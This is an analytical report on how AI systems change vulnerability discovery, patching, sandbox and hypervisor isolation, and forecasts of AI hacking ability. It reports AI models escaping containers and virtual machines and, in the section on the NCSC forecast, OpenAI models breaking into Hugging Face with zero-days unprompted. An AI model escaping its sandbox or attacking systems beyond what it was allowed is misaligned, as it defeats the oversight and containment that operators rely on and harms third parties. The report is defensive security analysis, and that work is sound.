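*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 RAND study of private zero-day exploits, reports that the underlying flaws stayed out of public knowledge for an average of 6.9 years after the group that held the exploits found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The flaws had been in the software for longer, since these figures exclude the time before the group found them.

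Bug collisions were rare. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over all 14 years of the group's records.

Ablon offers two explanations for the low collision rate. Flaws may be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. The collision rate alone can't show which is true. Fixing a flaw removes a real share of the supply if flaws are few and well hidden, but only a tiny part if they are numerous.

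The figures may not apply to other groups either. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a seller of zero-days who put the average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. Ablon could compare the group's collection only with public disclosures, so she could not count flaws that other governments or criminals had also found and kept secret. The true collision rate was probably higher.

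The lifetimes are weak evidence that some flaws are easier to find than others. If flaws had kept becoming public at the pace of the first year and a half, three quarters would have been public after 7.3 years, but it took 9.5 years. The pace could have slowed because outsiders found the easy flaws early and left the hard ones, or because people lost interest in old software.

### A model with easy and hard flaws

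A simple model shows how both sides of the dispute could be right. Suppose a program contains many flaws, and each unit of search finds flaw *i* at a rate *λᵢ*. A unit could be a week of an expert's time or a fixed number of runs of an AI model. The chance that flaw *i* survives a total effort *E* is exp(−*λᵢE*), so if developers fix every flaw that turns up, the expected number left is

*flaws left = Σ exp(−λᵢE)*

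and the number of new flaws that the next unit of search will find is about

*discovery rate = Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢE)*

The table describes a hypothetical program with 20 easy flaws (*λ* = 0.1) and 80 hard ones (*λ* = 0.001). An ordinary searcher works on it for 50 units, then a searcher 20 times better takes over. The last two columns give the number of flaws each searcher would find in the next unit.

| State of the program | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Ordinary searcher | Searcher 20 times better |
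|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 20 | 80 | 2.08 | 41.6 |
| After 50 units by the ordinary searcher | 0.13 | 76 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| After 50 more units by the better searcher | 0 | 28 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| After 150 units by the better searcher instead of 50 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

After the first 50 units, the ordinary searcher's discovery rate has fallen from 2.08 flaws per unit to 0.09. The average wait for a new flaw has risen from half a unit to 11 units, which makes the discovery part of the security margin 23 times as large. The program still has 76 of its 100 flaws, though it would look nearly clean to anyone watching only this searcher. The better searcher finds 1.8 flaws per unit, almost the ordinary searcher's starting rate.

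Fixing flaws therefore restores the safety margin against today's search tools but not against much better ones. If tools keep improving, the discovery rate can stay roughly constant for years, as in Rescorla's data, even as each tool runs out of flaws it can find.

Firefox provides a rough real-world check on whether the supply runs out. After Opus 4.6 had searched it, Mythos Preview helped Mozilla fix over ten times as many vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6 had, which suggests that the first search left many unfound.

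The example assumes that the new searcher is better at finding all flaws by the same factor, but a new kind of tool could improve most on the hard ones. If it were 100 times better at those and no better at the easy ones, it would find 7.6 flaws per unit after the first search, nearly four times the original rate. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument. The company accepts that the number of flaws is finite but expects each advance in AI to expose a new set that older tools could not reach. AISLE sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers believe the search will never end, but the Firefox results fit its argument.

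Defenders can use the better searcher too. In the example, they need to run it for about 150 units, three times as long as the first search, before an attacker with the same tool faces the odds that the ordinary searcher faced earlier. But an attacker who gets the tool first can search a program that still has 76 flaws.

### When the total is small

If the example is scaled down to a program with one easy flaw and four hard ones, the better searcher finds only 0.09 flaws per unit after the same first search. The program has a twentieth as many flaws, which cancels out the searcher being 20 times better.

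Firecracker has 50,000 lines of code, about a 28th of QEMU's 1.4 million. If both had the same number of flaws per line, choosing Firecracker would offset a 28-fold improvement in searching for flaws. But both also depend on KVM, which has 120,000 lines. With KVM included, Firecracker's total is only about nine times smaller than QEMU's, and including the rest of the host kernel reduces the advantage further.

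Nobody knows how many flaws Firecracker or QEMU has. Freedom to Tinker's rule of thumb is one serious flaw for every 3,000 lines of typical commercial code, which would give Firecracker about 17. Ozment and Schechter counted 6.6 reported flaws per million lines of OpenBSD code, which would give Firecracker about a third of a flaw. The OpenBSD figure underestimates the total because it leaves out flaws nobody had found, and the rule of thumb is probably too high for carefully written Rust. Most of the flaws counted in either estimate would not allow an escape. If the true number is near the lower figure, defenders could plausibly find every flaw in Firecracker's own code, but QEMU would have at least nine flaws even at the OpenBSD density.

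### What more computing power buys

In the model so far, one searcher is better than the other. Spending more on the same searcher has a different effect. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this effect for fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see which ones crash it. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs and estimated how the results would change with more machines.

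Adding machines can greatly shorten the time it takes to find the same flaws. With 512 machines instead of one, the average time to find a set of known flaws would fall from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But the number of machines needed to find additional flaws in the same time grows exponentially with the number of those flaws. For example, a searcher might have to double the number of machines for every new flaw.

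Böhme and Falk explain this with an equation of the same form as the model above. Their pattern appears if the values of *λ* are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, because each tenfold increase in effort then brings roughly the same number of new flaws within reach. AI models' success on SandboxEscapeBench rose with the token budget in a similar way.

The strongest argument that defenders can deplete the supply comes from Böhme and Falk. They imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws by running a fuzzer on 25,000 machines. Google then runs it on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker who ran the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw, and that even with 250 million machines the attacker would find no more than five.

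Böhme and Falk simulated millions of machines by compressing the timings in recordings of ordinary runs, which assumes that machines can share work without overhead. This assumption makes additional flaws look easier to find than they are, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion. But the result depends on the attacker using the same fuzzer, and an AI model that reads code and reasons about it can find flaws that a fuzzer would almost never trigger. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found had survived years of fuzzing. A defender who has matched an attacker's computing power is therefore still exposed if the attacker gets a better model.

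### New flaws arrive with new code

Developers keep adding flaws while others remove them. Of the 140 flaws in the OpenBSD study, 53 were in code that developers added or changed after the study began. Version 2.4 added 14 flaws in only 420,000 lines, almost four times as many per line as the original code. Much of the new code was for encryption and secure connections, which may have attracted more people looking for flaws. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

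If new flaws arrive steadily, the number in the program settles at a level where developers remove them as fast as they add them:

*flaws in stock = new flaws per unit of search ÷ λ*

Suppose one new hard flaw arrives for every 10 units of search. With the ordinary searcher (*λ* = 0.001), the stock settles at 100 flaws. With the better one (*λ* = 0.02), it settles at 5. An attacker who has the same searcher as the defenders needs 10 units per flaw in either case, because the larger stock exactly offsets the ordinary searcher's lower rate of finding each flaw. An attacker whose searcher is 20 times better than the defenders' needs half a unit per flaw.

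The supply of escapes from ordinary containers is therefore unlikely to run out, since the Linux kernel is large and changes constantly. Old flaws could become rare while new ones keep appearing. Vghost, for example, came from changes made long after the first version of KVM. If old flaws do become rare, how quickly defenders search new code will matter more than how many old flaws they have removed.

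### Bug collisions in 2026

Bug collisions, in which different people find the same bug, have become much more common in the Linux kernel. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, wrote that the kernel's security team was receiving two or three reports a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. The team was also getting duplicate reports every day, which he said had never happened before.

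In May, Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The kernel's documentation now warns that when a bug is found with AI, several researchers often find it on the same day. Tom's Hardware reports that the project therefore treats such bugs as public from the start. At least for flaws that widely available tools can find, secrecy lasts far less than the 6.9 years in RAND's study.

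Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026 had collisions too, but mostly in new AI products. The daily results that Childs published list 49 entries, of which 36 worked. Ten of those 36 (28%) used at least one bug that another team or the vendor already knew about.

| Target | Working demonstrations | With a full or partial collision |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools, such as coding agents | 21 | 9 |
| Operating systems, browsers and business servers | 12 | 1 |
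| Isolation software (ESXi and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit) | 3 | 0 |

Three demonstrations are too few to show that collisions in isolation software are rare, since the standard 95% interval allows a true rate as high as 71%. In 2025, one of the two ESXi escapes did include a collision. The contest results therefore show no sign that researchers are running out of hypervisor flaws, but so few demonstrations could easily fail to reveal a shortage.

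Withdrawals may hide further collisions, because a team whose bug is fixed before the contest has nothing to demonstrate. Five of the 49 entries withdrew. Childs' first-day results list two for Firefox and one for LM Studio, a program for running AI models, and the second day's results add one each for Safari and Red Hat Linux. If all five were collisions, the share would rise from 28% to 37%. The Firefox withdrawals were probably collisions over the flaw that GPT-5.5 had helped to find. The causes of the others are unknown. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) says only that there were more withdrawals than the organisers expected.

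All the contestants Trend Micro asked had used language models, and many had used them to look for bugs. That could explain why several teams found similar bugs in the coding agents. The products were also new, and easy flaws should be common in code that few people have searched.

There is some evidence that different companies' tools find the same flaws. According to a Patch the Planet write-up quoted in a post on the forum Hacker News, OpenAI's Codex Security independently found code patterns matching four of six published flaws in dnsmasq, a small network program. Six flaws are a tiny sample, and the post is a second-hand source.

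### What a rising collision rate would prove

A rising collision rate means that searchers are increasingly finding the same flaws, but many others can remain. In the example, suppose two ordinary searchers work independently on the unpatched program for 50 units each. Each finds about 23.8 flaws, and the other also finds 19.9 of them, a collision rate of 84%. About 72 of the 100 flaws remain unknown to both.

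Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. The same method would give

*estimated total = 23.8 × 23.8 ÷ 19.9 ≈ 28*

when the true total is 100. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If they aren't, it mainly counts the easy ones.

Collisions also rise when more people search. If one group of outsiders finds 5.7% of a stockpile each year, ten independent and equally good groups would find 44% of it, even if the software didn't change. Shared tools raise the collision rate further, because copies of the same model tend to look in the same places and make the same mistakes. Both explanations fit the kernel reports of 2026, which rose more than tenfold in about two years while many researchers were using the same few AI products.

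Fixing a flaw does more good when the collision rate is high. If an attacker would probably have found the same flaw within weeks, the fix prevents a real attack, whereas Rescorla could argue in 2004 that nobody else would have found it. A high collision rate also reduces the value of a secret stockpile of flaws that AI can find, but not of flaws that only a better searcher can find. An attacker with an unreleased model could hold those for years.

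If searchers as different as human experts, fuzzers and several companies' models kept finding the same few flaws in a program such as Firecracker, that would be stronger evidence that few others remain. An even better test would be to run one model on every new version of KVM with the same budget, then run a newer model on the same versions. If both models found fewer and fewer flaws in successive versions, the supply would probably be running out. If only the older model did, KVM would just be running out of flaws that the older model could find.

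curl is the nearest public case, and its supply has not run out. The single vulnerability that Mythos Preview found in May looked like depletion, but another Anthropic scan found five more six months later.

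## How far patching and redesign can restore the margin

A fix doesn't protect a host until it is installed, and attackers can read it in the meantime. Defenders can shorten that delay or redesign the isolation layers so that fewer flaws lead to an escape. Faster patching mainly helps against known vulnerabilities. Redesign also helps against zero-days, but most new designs still run on an ordinary host kernel.

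### How long fixes take to arrive

Three studies from November 2026 measured different parts of the patch gap. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied the large companies that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) used the public history of the Linux kernel. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) followed kernel fixes to Google's Pixel phones.

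| Start of the delay | End of the delay | Typical length | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher reports a flaw to one of the companies | Company ships a fix | About 109 days | Mosk |
| Developer writes a kernel fix | Maintainer accepts it | 5 days | Beale |
| Kernel fix becomes public | Fix reaches Android's common kernel | 22 days, or at least 71 with unpatched cases | Shehada and Qian |
| Kernel fix becomes public | Fix reaches Pixel phones | 181 days | Shehada and Qian |
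| Company announces a flaw | Linux distributions ship the fix | 1 day | Mosk |

The first figure is a geometric mean and the others are medians. Distributions look fast partly because the measurement starts at the announcement, and they have often had advance warning by then. Attackers can usually read a kernel fix in public source code before any announcement. Even by the more favorable measure, about one in six of these companies' flaws had no fix in a distribution after 90 days.

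The 181-day figure comes from only eight cases, and phones get updates more slowly than servers. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that kernel fixes often take dozens of days to reach distributions, and more than half a year if they are overlooked. Ubuntu's delay of at least 22 days for Januscape fits that range. Cloud companies patch their own hosts and rarely publish how long this takes, so customers usually can't check.

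Some fixes arrive late because nobody recognises them as security fixes, as happened with the ones Debian 12 lacked when GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped. Better labels would help only a little. Since February 2024 the Linux project has given a CVE to every kernel fix with a plausible security consequence, and Beale counts 8,283 such fixes in the first eleven months of 2026. With so many, a distribution's staff can no longer tell from a CVE which fixes are urgent. Shehada and Qian exploited 17 kernel flaws that all had CVEs, but Android's security bulletins listed only three of them. Weiner (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, studied 6,464 kernel CVEs and found that how fast a fix spreads depends on the age of the kernel version, not on the CVE's severity score.

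Running a recent kernel and installing every update is therefore safer than picking out the important ones. Trail of Bits now calls a distribution with rapid updates "a requirement", although its engineer had long preferred an older one for its stability. But updates also bring mistakes. Before 2026, for every 20 fixes, kernel developers wrote about one further fix within six months. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) finds that most incomplete security fixes in the kernel went unnoticed for 50 to 200 days. A fully updated host can therefore contain flaws that its operator believes are fixed.

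### How quickly attackers follow

The best-known measure of attackers' speed is the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw. Google's figures are 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident response company Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) interprets the negative average as meaning that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists.

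The average can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers use nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it, the average is about minus 7 days. The fall since 2018 could therefore reflect more zero-day attacks, faster use of patches or both. It also began before AI systems could write such exploits. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

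Mosk's data extend into 2026 and look better for defenders. Compared with Chinese companies without access to Mythos Preview, companies with early access saw the share of their disclosed flaws that attackers used within a month fall by about two thirds from 1.4%. But these companies also disclosed more than twice as many flaws, which would have cut the share by about 55% even if attackers had used the same number as before. The result shows that the extra disclosures did not lead to extra attacks, but it is only weak evidence that attacks became rarer.

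An AI system can make patching less protective even if it never finds a new flaw, because attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Shehada and Qian built a system to measure this. It read public kernel fixes, discarded those for code an ordinary Android app can't reach, and had an AI agent try to trigger each remaining flaw and then build an exploit. The agent used publicly available models and had no web search, so it could not copy a published exploit. From 152 candidate flaws, the system reproduced 38 and produced 17 working exploits with Android's normal defences switched on. The task resembles a kernel escape from a container because an Android app, though not in a container, shares a kernel with the rest of the phone and sits behind a filter similar to a container's.

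The successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees, and typically worked in 90% of trials. These medians exclude the candidates that failed, but if all 152 candidates had cost $321 each, the total would come to about $2,900 per working exploit, still a small fraction of an expert's fee.

The effect on an operator depends on how quickly the operator patches:

*days exposed = patch gap − days to build an exploit*

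RAND found that human developers took a median of 22 days to write an exploit. An operator who installed every fix within 14 days would have stayed ahead of a developer working at that pace. If an AI agent needs only 14 hours, the same operator is exposed for more than 13 of those 14 days. A phone that waits 181 days for a fix would have been exposed to the human developer for 159 days, and is exposed to the agent for about 180. AI therefore harms operators who patch fairly promptly the most, because patching used to protect them.

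Maintainers can use the same kind of system to find out which fixes matter. Testing every candidate at a few hundred dollars each would be cheap for Google or a large Linux distribution, and would guide their staff better than severity scores do.

### Whether repair keeps up with discovery

Volunteers who maintain open-source software are falling behind on fixing reported flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to them by 22 May 2026. On 2 November, more than five months later, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches in total, including patches for flaws reported after May. So at most 39% of the flaws reported by May had a known patch by November, although the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are wrong or trivial and Anthropic can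 miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average can include only the flaws that already had a patch, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Businesses fixing their own code moved much faster and used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

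Paying people to write patches also helps. Under Patch the Planet, maintainers have accepted about 70% of the patches its engineers have written. But 67% of the issues the programme has reported still have no patch, according to Trail of Bits. Writing a suitable patch seems to be a bigger obstacle than getting maintainers to accept it, though the engineers may have started with the easiest issues.

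Mosk found that the large companies fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative about as quickly as before, even though their disclosures more than doubled. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This is reassuring only about disclosed flaws. Anthropic's partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, while Mosk estimates about 470 extra disclosures a month. The undisclosed flaws could be waiting for repair, and the study would not detect them.

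The Linux kernel matters most for escapes, and its developers have kept up so far. In 2026 they fixed flaws with CVEs at about three times the earlier rate, while the typical wait for a maintainer to accept a fix rose only from 4.8 days to 5.2. First-time contributors wrote 38% of the summer's fixes to code more than six months old, and at least 30% of these fixes involved AI. However, the share of fixes with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7% in a year. AI models did most of the analysis and writing for Beale's draft study, but anyone can check its counts against the kernel's public history.

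There is little sign yet that the rush has produced worse fixes. Kernel fixes with CVEs needed an average of 4.4 further fixes per 100 within 90 days if they were written in 2025, and 2.5 if they were written between May and August 2026. AI may be helping people write better fixes, or everyone may be too busy with old code to check the new code. Beale expects data from the first half of 2027 to show which explanation is right.

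Queueing theory suggests that trouble could arrive suddenly. In a simple model, the average wait for repair grows with the share of time that maintainers are busy:

*waiting time ∝ share busy ÷ (1 − share busy)*

Beale estimates that if flaws keep turning up at the rate of summer 2026, kernel maintainers will face about two and a half times their historical workload. A team that used to be busy 30% of the time would be busy 75% of the time, and the average wait would rise sevenfold. A team that used to be busy 40% of the time would have no slack left, and its backlog would keep growing. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that teams with no slack also get worse at picking out the urgent flaws. Nobody has measured how busy kernel maintainers are, so it is unknown how close they are to running out of slack.

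Even if repair kept pace, it would restore the margin mainly against searchers no better than the defenders' own, as in the model with easy and hard flaws. Beale argues on different grounds for a similar conclusion, that faster patching can't restore security by itself.

### Smaller programs and safer languages

Removing code is the simplest redesign, but it prevents only some escapes. Only three of the eleven virtual machine flaws in the public record involve devices or features that Firecracker lacks, and GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a version of QEMU that had only the features its user needed.

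Memory-safe languages prevent a larger class of mistakes. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each reported that about 70% of their serious flaws were memory errors. The kernel is mostly written in C, and the number of fixes to its older code that mention one of two common memory errors rose from about 170 a quarter to about 1,300 by summer 2026. A language that prevented these errors would have made much of that work unnecessary.

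The protection has two limits. Programmers can still make logic mistakes in a safe language. BuildKit and runc account for eight of the twelve container flaws in the public record, though both are written mostly in Go, the language of gVisor's Sentry. Low-level code also has to bypass some of the language's checks, as Firecracker's 2019 memory error showed. Anthropic's dashboard lists a second memory error in Firecracker, the high-severity CVE-2026-5747, which a Claude model found. Two such errors in more than six years is still a good record for software that runs hostile code every day, although few people were looking until recently.

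### What a proof covers

Formal verification goes further: developers write a precise description of what a program should do, then prove that the code always does it, with a computer checking every step. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel that can also serve as a hypervisor. If the proof's assumptions hold, the verified code has no memory errors for an attacker to find, however capable the attacker is. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from reading or changing each other's data.

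The original proof of the seL4 microkernel covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, KVM's 120,000 lines would take more than 270 person-years, and KVM relies on the rest of the Linux kernel, which is far larger. Amazon has therefore verified only a small component. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart on its newest servers, with a machine-checked proof of that separation. AI systems that write proofs could make it practical to verify more code, but developers would have to update each proof as the code changed.

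A proof leaves several things out:

- It assumes that the processor works as documented. The seL4 proofs do not cover leaks through the timing of shared hardware.
- It covers only the code that its authors included. Amazon's engineers had machine-checked parts of Firecracker before a Claude model found the 2026 flaw.
- It shows that the code matches the description. If the description omits something an attacker cares about, the proof does too.
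- It can't stop an operator from configuring the system badly.

The last gap has already let models bypass a layer of isolation. While building SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found four escape routes they had not intended. Two of them used default login credentials in the virtual machine layer, so the models got into the virtual machine without breaking the container, and a verified hypervisor would not have stopped them. Kutscher also reports that ransomware groups targeted virtualization management systems in 2025. Compromising one of these systems can give an attacker control of every guest without an escape.

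### Why extra layers help less than they seem to

Operators can put one boundary inside another, for example a container inside a microVM. Suppose an attacker with a fixed budget has a 10% chance of breaking each layer. If the flaws are independent, the chance of breaking three layers is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. But if the layers share a component, one flaw in it may defeat them all. Where *c* is the chance of finding such a flaw and *p* is the chance of breaking each layer separately, the chance of an escape through *n* layers is

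*c + (1 − c) × pⁿ*

The table uses *p* = 10% and *c* = 2%. Both numbers are only illustrations.

| Layers | Chance of escape, independent flaws | Chance of escape, with a shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The shared component accounts for about two thirds of the remaining risk with two layers and nearly all of it with three, so further layers hardly help. In most of these designs, that component is the host kernel. Firecracker runs on it, and the jailer that confines Firecracker is built from the kernel's filters and namespaces, so a kernel flaw that a guest can reach may defeat both, as PwnEscape did in the lab. gVisor has the same weakness wherever the Sentry passes a program's request to the host. Reducing the host code that a guest can reach therefore lowers the risk more than adding a fourth layer.

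A better attacker also weakens every layer at once. If a new model raises the chance of breaking each of three independent layers from 10% to 30%, the chance of breaking all three rises from 0.1% to 2.7%, a 27-fold increase. Stacked layers are still much safer than a single one, but the chance of breaking them all grows faster than the chance of breaking one, which only triples.

The chances multiply only if the attacker has one limited attempt. Someone who can rehearse on a private computer can finish one exploit before starting the next, so the costs add instead. Three layers that cost $50,000 each to break then cost $150,000 in total. An agent confined to a monitored server can't rehearse this way, which supports Trail of Bits' advice to limit how long agents run and to give them a fresh environment each time.

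### Official advice on isolation

Official advice ranked hypervisors above containers before AI systems could find escapes. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, says containers generally provide weaker isolation than hypervisors and notes that a system can use both. For payment card systems, *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) describes guidance to consider hypervisor-level isolation or a dedicated sandbox for high-risk containers.

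The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants agents to run in a sandbox at all times and warns that they could find and exploit vulnerabilities in it. The guidance describes a scale of isolation, from an agent sharing a machine with other work with no barrier between them to an agent on dedicated hardware. It also recommends several layers of isolation, regular checks of their configuration, no network access by default and a way to stop an agent immediately.

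The escapes of 2026 support treating a hypervisor as the minimum for any agent that can search for flaws, and dedicated hardware as the safer choice for the most capable agents. Customers on dedicated hardware don't share a host kernel, so an agent that takes over its host finds no other customer there, but the machine still needs a network boundary.

Many developers have not reached that minimum. Marchand and colleagues note that large cloud providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and many developers' own tools still rely on ordinary Docker containers. Those users could gain more by moving their agents into a virtual machine with existing software than by waiting for a verified kernel.

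## Expert forecasts and official thresholds

No published forecast seems to give a date or probability for an AI system escaping a container or hypervisor. The closest forecasts cover AI hacking in general, the number of published flaws, or the harm AI may cause. Most of those that can already be checked against events underestimated progress.

### What the NCSC expected by 2027

The closest official forecast is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

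| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Term | Approximate probability | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers exploit known vulnerabilities | Almost certain | 95% or more | Correct, judging by tests |
| AI improves zero-day discovery and exploitation by skilled attackers who can adapt or build models | Highly likely | 80–90% | Probably correct |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Too vague to score |
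| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% | Probably wrong |

The last judgement is the most relevant to escapes. The NCSC added that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". In August 2026, GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from QEMU and KVM while an engineer did little more than restart the computer. That summer, OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face using zero-days, without anyone telling them to. The claim that such work needs a skilled human is therefore wrong. The forecast may still hold for criminals and governments, since no public case shows either running a fully automated attack on a well-defended organisation.

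Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score:

*Brier score = (probability − outcome)²*

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the automated attacks count as having happened, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The NCSC's zero-day judgement, at 85%, scores 0.02, but it was the easier forecast to get right. The NCSC said only that AI would "enhance" zero-day work, which almost any improvement would satisfy. It also correctly warned that technical surprise was likely.

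### Why a 2025 survey underestimated hacking

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Respondents predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of the year. The last column shows the predicted rise divided by the actual rise, both measured from the starting scores given in the survey.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Predicted rise as a share of the actual rise |
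|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

The hacking forecast was too low, and it was the furthest off. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

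These respondents underestimated AI's hacking ability even though half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines soonest predicted hacking progress no more accurately than the rest.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. The median answer was a 60% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.16. One benchmark and one rating are weak evidence that forecasters underestimate progress, but the time-horizon trend erred in the same direction, putting the first escape from a general-purpose virtual machine three years too late.

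### Forecasts of flaws and of harm

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicts how many CVEs will appear each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives FIRST's median forecast for 2026, made in February, as 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. On 15 June FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000, partly because of AI-assisted discovery, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

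How far the February forecast missed depends on the baseline. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) found that CVE publications were 46% above the forecast by the end of April and attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations. But Gamblin puts the February forecast at 43,757, while FIRST announced a median of 59,427. Gamblin's figures imply about 20,300 CVEs in four months, only 2% more than a third of FIRST's median.

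Even the June figure now looks too low. VulnCheck's estimate that Anthropic's 442 CVEs were about 0.5% of the year's total implies between 80,000 and 98,000 CVEs by November, which is still within February's wide interval. The total matters little for forecasting escapes, because it could double without including any new ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts think there is a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives an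 overall chance of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

Cyberattacks were among the causes respondents mentioned most often, along with errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An escape would count only if it led to harm on that scale, so a respondent could expect AI systems to find escapes cheaply next year and still give a low probability.

The same experts forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI records, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031 they expect $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The higher figure implies growth of about 22% a year, less than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Many of the experts expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the losses, so escapes could become common without much effect on this number either.

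### Company thresholds as forecasts

AI companies publish thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A threshold has no date, but the plans attached to it suggest what the company expected.

| Company | Threshold | Ability required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, or whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | First model treated as High in February 2026 |
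| OpenAI | Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, without human help | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 |
| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gemini 3.1 Pro was below it |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its main policy | None | None |

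OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out the first two thresholds in April 2025. OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. That suggests the company thought it had time to decide, but Astra reached the threshold less than 17 months later.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later.

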